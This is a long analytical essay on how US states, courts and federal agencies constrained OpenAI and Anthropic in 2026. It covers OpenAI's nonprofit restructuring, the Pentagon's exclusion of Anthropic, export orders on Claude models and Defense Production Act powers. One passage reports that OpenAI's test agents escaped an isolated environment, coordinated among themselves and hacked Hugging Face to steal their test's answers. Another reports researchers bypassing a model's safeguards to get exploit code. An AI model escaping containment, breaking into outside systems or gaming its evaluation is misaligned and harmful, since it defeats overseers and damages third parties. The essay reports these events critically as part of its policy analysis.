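| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the business's directors and can remove them | Lasts only while the nonprofit keeps its special Class N shares |
| Safety decisions | The business's directors may consider only the mission | "Safety and security issues" has no definition |
| Model releases | The nonprofit's safety committee can demand changes or stop a release | Other changes to the committee's powers require only advance notice |
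| Major changes | California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission | Notice is not a veto |
| Reporting | Yearly public reports, and quarterly meetings between senior staff and the attorney general's office | No outside audit |

The commitment on safety decisions is much stricter than the balancing test in ordinary PBC law. OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all when deciding safety and security issues. This rule is in both the company's charter and the memorandum. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a competitor was about to take OpenAI's customers would break it, though the same reasoning would be normal at most companies.

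The nonprofit could give up its control of OpenAI's business, because the memorandum leaves its board free to surrender the Class N shares that provide it. (These are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares, which carry almost no votes.) Nearly all of the nonprofit's board members also sit on the board of the business. Surrendering the shares would almost certainly count as a change of control, so California would have three weeks' notice in which to go to court.

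### Did the nonprofit give up too much?

The critics' main complaint about money concerns the old profit caps. The nonprofit exchanged its claim to everything above them for 26 percent of the company and the warrant. A simple model shows what was at stake. Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a total of $V$, and the old caps would have let everyone else keep at most $C$. The nonprofit would have received

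$$\text{old: } \max(0,\; V - C) \qquad \text{new: } 0.26\,V$$

The nonprofit receives the same amount under both arrangements when $V = C/0.74$, or about $1.35\,C$. It receives more under the new arrangement below that value, and more under the old one above it. This calculation leaves out the warrant and any later share sales that dilute the nonprofit's stake, but it explains most of the disagreement. The nonprofit made a good trade if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company. But if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history, which is the case OpenAI created the caps for, most of the money that would have gone to a charity will go to shareholders. Neither attorney general's document includes an estimate of what the claim the nonprofit gave up was worth.

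Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and AI policy advocates, calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public." It does accept that the nonprofit now has a large stake, worth close to $200 billion by its September estimate, and can start spending sooner. The nonprofit planned to give away at least $1 billion in its first year of grants, about half a percent of the stake. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent a year. The comparison is a little unfair to a new organization whose wealth is almost all in unlisted shares. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, by the end of 2026. If he believes that, it is odd for the nonprofit to spend so slowly.

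Other critics think the nonprofit's control means little in practice. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory", since he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. That overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although Altman's return within days somewhat supports Weissman's case. Some better evidence of control has since come from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He testified in Musk's trial that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had pushed back.

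OpenAI replies that a lab at the frontier needs far more capital than donors will give, and that investors will not provide it on a charity's terms. It also says the nonprofit now has both control and the means to become one of the best-funded charities in the world. The argument about capital is convincing, but it doesn't settle how much the nonprofit should have received for the caps. The testimony of Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, weakened OpenAI's claim about control. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the business as the part that "ensures safety", although the memorandum gives the nonprofit's committee the final say on safety.

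### What happens if OpenAI breaks its commitments

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Bonta's decision not to object was also conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI told his office, so he might be able to reopen the restructuring if OpenAI withheld something important. Jennings told Delaware Public Media in *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) that she would sue if she had to.

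A breach can reach court only if somebody notices it. In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It found OpenAI clearly complying with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially breached, including the safety rule and the promise to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs. The nonprofit had no chief executive, and the campaign found no sign of any employees assigned to help the safety committee, whose members are part-time directors. It also noted that OpenAI still had to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment that month appears to fill that gap. The first yearly report on the mission was due in late October.

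The most serious test so far began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped from an environment that should have been isolated. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to their test. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The company took a week to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

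This may have been negligent, but negligence alone doesn't break the safety rule. The rule limits what directors may consider when they make a decision, and the decision to keep testing may never have reached them. To prove a breach, an attorney general would probably need records of directors weighing the business cost of a delay. It would be easier to ask whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warning signs and, if it didn't, whether OpenAI had given it the information and staff it needed to oversee the company.

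On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, asking a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). A state could make the same allegation against a company that had never been a charity.

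### The 42-state investigation

The largest group of states investigating OpenAI is also looking at its conduct as a seller of products. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, news emerged that 42 attorneys general were investigating it together. New York subpoenaed documents on advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, health and other personal data, the treatment of children and older people, and OpenAI's models and internal policies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. The published topics concern harm to users, not the restructuring or the nonprofit's assets.

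In a statement, OpenAI said it would respond constructively and pointed to its existing protections, including age prediction and parental controls (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). The coalition of states does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or settlement since. A subpoena is only a demand for information, and multistate investigations often take years.

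Several states have acted outside the coalition. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, treating ChatGPT as a defective product. After the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records and stop the kind of test that had led to the break-in. Alabama's attorney general, one of the 15, then issued a subpoena under the state's law against deceptive trade practices, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

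Consumer-protection law gives states far more reach than charity law does. Any state whose residents use ChatGPT can investigate how OpenAI sells it, and could do the same to Anthropic or Google. Violating these laws usually carries fines, while violating the California memorandum does not. States can use them to punish a company that advertises its safety and then neglects it, but not to require a company to serve humanity.

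## Government as customer: the Anthropic and Pentagon case

A government that buys from a lab can hurt it just by ending its purchases, without first persuading a court that the lab broke the law, as state attorneys general must. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went much further and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier's product from its systems and from contractors' work on them. Less than a month apart, one federal court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, and another upheld the exclusion.

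### How a contract gives each side leverage

A government's direct payments to a lab are often the smaller part of its leverage over that lab. Defense contractors build AI models into the products they sell to the military, and they have to drop a model if the Pentagon stops accepting work that relies on it. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company told a court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's annual value.

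A lab's leverage comes largely from its usage policy, the list of things that customers agree not to do with a model. Customers usually license a model on the lab's terms rather than own it. Federal agencies have long bought commercial software under the same licenses as everyone else, as long as those licenses fit federal law and the agency's needs. If one lab's model is clearly the best, an agency has to accept the lab's limits, negotiate to remove them, or use a worse model.

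Labs also train models to refuse certain requests. These refusals take effect whatever the contract allows, whereas a usage policy works only if the customer follows it. The difference mattered in court because the Pentagon had objected to Anthropic's contract terms, but much of its legal defense concerned how the model might behave.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

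For a long time, the Pentagon did not object to Anthropic's restrictions. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the $200 million agreement in July 2025. The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the supplier's policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

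Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that could disappear as models improve. He argued that AI makes surveillance possible in ways lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws, and better models would make that problem worse.

The all-lawful-uses clause gives the government more freedom than it may seem to. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the department wrote and can change. The directive requires human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Government agencies can also buy location records and other personal data about Americans from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and an AI model could turn scattered records into a profile of almost anyone. In a brief supporting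 Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argued that existing law is inadequate for AI surveillance. Under the clause, a lab's permission would expand automatically whenever Congress or the department relaxed a rule. The Pentagon responds that elected officials should decide those rules, and that a company whose limits go beyond the law is making military policy without a mandate.

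### From refusal to exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

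On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the US military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military, own large stakes in Anthropic, and provide much of its computing power.

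On March 2 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. But that morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

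The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, a day after Hegseth's announcement, so the Pentagon was replacing a supplier in wartime. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use the company. Anthropic called this contradictory, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A military can distrust a supplier and still need time to replace it, so the transition period alone is weak evidence of a contradiction. It is harder to explain why an official who feared sabotage would be close to signing a new contract. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

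### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's principle by allowing all lawful purposes in the contract, but said it had red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The published wording on weapons forbids autonomous use only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so a change in department policy would change the limit.

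After public criticism, OpenAI and the department strengthened the surveillance terms within days, adding language that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a further agreement to use its services. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater". That was partly unfair, because the revised surveillance clause came close to what Anthropic had wanted, though his criticism fits the weapons clause better.

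OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety software around them and assigns engineers with security clearances to the work. This arguably gives OpenAI more power to interfere with a model in use than Anthropic had, since Anthropic couldn't reach Claude once it was on the Pentagon's systems. If the Pentagon's main fear was that a supplier could cut off its AI during an operation, OpenAI's setup should have worried it more. This suggests that officials cared most about who had the right to limit how the AI was used.

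### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two statutes that use similar names for supply chain risk but define it differently. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 to protect military systems from tampering. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which Congress passed when it was worried about foreign suppliers such as the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

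| | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252) | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude a supplier | The secretary of defense | The head of an agency |
| Where the risk comes from | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
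| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology products that the statute covers |
| Advance notice to the supplier | None in the statute | Required, unless national security is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

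Both statutes require a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion made under FASCSA. Section 3252 has no such rule, so a supplier can use the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency, which begins in a district court. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the same exclusion in two courts, and on March 9 it filed one case in Washington and another in San Francisco, where it is based. The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's post.

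### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but under the First Amendment it can't use that freedom to punish protected speech. A company claiming retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

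Rita Lin, the San Francisco judge, temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The evidence of motive came largely from officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found no record of anyone at the Pentagon raising a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, although the two limits had been in place for two years.

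The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. The timing partly supports this argument, since Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, before Amodei's public refusal, and carried out the threat when the deadline passed. Lin drew a good answer from the government's own court filings, in which its lawyers said that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, Lin reasoned, signing would not have removed the supposed danger, so the refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation.

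Courts usually give the government more leeway when it manages its own contracts. They weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's practical needs, using a test first developed for public employees. Lin held that this test did not apply, because banning a company from every federal agency and from business with private firms goes far beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would lose under the test anyway. A fear of sabotaged military systems cannot justify an order that also covered agencies with no national security role. The order's breadth is probably the strongest evidence in the case that the government was punishing Anthropic.

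Anthropic also won on narrower grounds:

- Lin read section 3252 as covering covert attacks by an enemy. A company that openly argues over contract terms doesn't become an "adversary".
- The Pentagon never explained which less intrusive measures it had considered. Its own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it while he was negotiating with the company.
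- Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the measures took effect, and Lin saw no emergency that could excuse this.
- The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic.

A hearing could have let Anthropic correct a basic technical mistake. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model already installed there, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The government then dropped the claim about a remote shutdown and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

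Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She objected to the government punishing Anthropic, and an ordinary decision to let the contract end would probably have survived a legal challenge.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" and "deny"

In the Washington case, three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while they considered Anthropic's challenge. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that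 Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. They relied mainly on the limits that Anthropic builds into its models. The company trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, and such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

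The legal question was whether this fits FASCSA's definition. Anthropic argued that the statute covers only hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains how Katsas rejected that argument. He took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, and for Katsas it mattered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." On these definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse a task both controls the model's design and declines to allow a use that the customer wants.

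The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, devoted her dissent to this question. She read the same words in context and, drawing on the law's history, concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor that can enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The word "risk" would then add almost nothing, because the supplier's ordinary product design would already meet the definition.

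The statutory text supports each side in part. FASCSA applies to "any person", while section 3252 requires an "adversary", so the two courts could reach different results without contradicting each other on the wording. "Maliciously" also applies to only one item in FASCSA's list. But Henderson's reading is better, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and lawyers normally read a general word like that in light of the specific ones before it. Katsas's definition of "manipulate" describes what every software company does to its product, and his definition of "deny" would cover requiring a password.

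In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, the law scholar Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. He accepts that such history is not decisive. It is likely to persuade some judges but not others, especially those who think the phrase "any person" is clear.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let the company contest the decision. Lin had found retaliation and an unlawful lack of notice on many of the same facts.

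The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under FASCSA, while Lin was also reviewing a ban across the whole government and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from private companies. Those broader measures look much more like punishment. But the courts also disagreed about the March 3 decision itself and about the incident involving the overseas operation. The D.C. Circuit majority said the incident created real doubt about whether Claude would work. Lin found that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the operation, that nobody had tried to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took any measures against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. Such an inquiry could reasonably worry a commander, but it is weak evidence of a plan to interfere.

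### How much control can a military leave to a supplier?

The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability and doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious. Officers plan operations around tools they expect to work, but nobody can fully inspect a large AI model to predict what it will refuse, and the company that trains it decides which requests it should resist. Testing reduces the uncertainty but can't cover every situation that a war might produce. If a supplier has also announced that it will not support certain lawful operations, a commander has reason to wonder how the next version will behave.

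According to Michael, Anthropic said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin saw this as an offer to relax the rules, but a commander would also be alarmed at needing a supplier's permission during a war. Suppliers have limited military operations before. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service for an attack on Russian ships near Crimea, though the United States was not the customer in that case.

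Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. The briefs show that people with military experience disagree about what the military needs, though the number on each side doesn't settle the law.

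Thayer's argument gives the Pentagon an excellent reason not to buy Claude, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk, because the department could have ended the contract and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the transition. The government's best reply is that Claude could still reach military systems through subcontractors, where the Pentagon doesn't choose the software. Lin noted that Michael never raised this concern in his memo and that ordinary contracting rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors. Those rules also give a company more protection before the government excludes it.

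Anthropic's supporters worry most about how far the majority's reasoning extends. Software licenses commonly restrict what customers may do, and many products enforce those restrictions automatically. If openly stated terms can amount to manipulation, an agency head who dislikes a supplier's conditions can threaten to exclude it from government work. The supplier must then give in or risk losing other customers too. According to an early analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Claude did raise real questions about a vendor's reliability, but the designation went beyond what the law allows. That seems to me to describe the problem correctly, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the legal limit much harder to enforce.

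The ruling could also make suppliers less open. Anthropic wrote its limits into a contract, where the Pentagon could read them and choose another supplier. A company that fears exclusion might not disclose what its model will refuse to do, which would leave the military with less warning. FASCSA still requires an agency head to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures won't work. Those findings protect suppliers only if judges examine them closely, but the majority called for "more deference" on national security.

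### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings and with Lin's.

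Anthropic's complaint about notice has some support from the same court. In August, the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given the Chinese sensor maker Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that decision and saw no good reason to give Anthropic less protection. The government can answer that FASCSA allows officials to delay notice in an emergency, but it would have to show that there was one.

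The full court rehears a case only if a majority of its active judges agree, which rarely happens. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a majority will probably agree this time, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a prediction, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances. The petition was still pending in late November.

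The exclusion remains in force for Pentagon work. Lawyers at Blank Rome have suggested that contractors consider stopping all use of Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That would go further than the exclusion requires, but a contractor may find it easier to drop Claude than to prove that none of its military work depends on the model. A decision to rehear the case would not by itself lift the exclusion, and even a final victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

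## Powers to compel, block or seize

The Pentagon can stop buying Claude, but the government needs compulsory powers to keep the model from other customers or to make Anthropic build a version it refuses to build. In 2026 officials used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models and threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against the company. No president has tried to seize an AI lab. The table lists the main powers from mildest to strongest.

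| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What the lab must do | Payment | How the lab can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | A security risk from foreign access | Commerce Department | Get a license or cut off foreigners | None | Apply for a license, or sue on narrow grounds |
| DPA priority order | A national defense need | The president, usually through agencies | Accept the order and fill it first | The normal price | Ask Commerce for an exception, then sue |
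| Seizure under the Military Selective Service Act | Refusal of certain military orders | The president | Hand over a plant or other facility | "Fair and just" compensation | Sue to stop it, or over the price |
| Taking under a new statute | Whatever Congress specifies | Congress, then the president | Hand over shares, models or the whole business | Fair market value | Sue, mostly over the price |

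### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the company received a Commerce Department order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willful export violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, which made partial compliance risky.

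The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

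Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which the method got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

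If those tests are right, the order did little to keep this capability from attackers. Anthropic stood to gain from that result, but it named the rival models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to CAISI as the office that does such assessments.

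On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on June 30 he told Anthropic it no longer needed a license for either model. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding work. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most powerful future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for their research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to say how much the order added. But Commerce never had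 to pay for the shutdown or defend it in court.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned. A longer case would have been difficult because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. Anthropic had used that procedure against the Pentagon in San Francisco. Someone challenging an export-control decision has to show that Commerce went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution.

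### Is using a model remotely an export?

Legion had a good argument that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two sources of authority cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a license where a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order, though, applied the same license requirement to foreigners of every nationality, whether or not they had any link to military intelligence.

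The harder problem for Commerce is that an export normally involves sending something. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users never receive its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power.

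The government's possible replies support a narrower order than the one it issued:

- Foreign labs can train their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation, so access might eventually give away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version.
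- An answer that helps someone build a controlled cyberattack tool might itself count as controlled technology, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.
- The weights themselves fit export law best. Controlling them would have kept them from Anthropic's foreign researchers and left ordinary users alone.

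Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein found the government's authority "facially plausible." The Harvard essay, published after the letter, found the legal backing "novel and uncertain." The essay's judgment is more convincing because the letter turned out to target the models themselves rather than particular answers.

Commerce may also have skipped the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). Kessler later testified that no interagency review took place and that none was required. That fits the usual practice for "is informed" letters, but it doesn't explain how Commerce could also rely on the emerging-technology provision.

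Commerce has since moved its published rules away from models. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restricts chips in data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A lab therefore can't check a published list to learn whether its model needs a license, but Commerce can still try to impose a license requirement overnight by letter.

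### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready for release while Anthropic's models were still under the order. On June 26 OpenAI gave it to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the norm, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer networks. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it broadly on July 9.

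OpenAI's freedom to refuse is less certain. Altman spoke with Lutnick two days before the preview, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Unnamed sources said Lutnick warned him against a public release without prior approval (Tom's Hardware). When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official cited President Trump's June 2 order, which rejected mandatory licensing.

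The official's description is probably legally correct, since no order compelling OpenAI to wait has come to light. But Altman made the decision two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to Anthropic. Kessler openly made the connection in July, saying companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. The informal request was also harder to fight than an order would have been, because OpenAI had no license to apply for and no written decision to put before a judge.

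### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Export controls can block access to a model, but they can't make a lab supply it. The Defense Production Act (DPA) can compel supply to a limited extent, by putting the government's orders ahead of other customers'. The president has delegated most of this authority to agencies, and the Defense Department places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year, mostly for routine military supplies.

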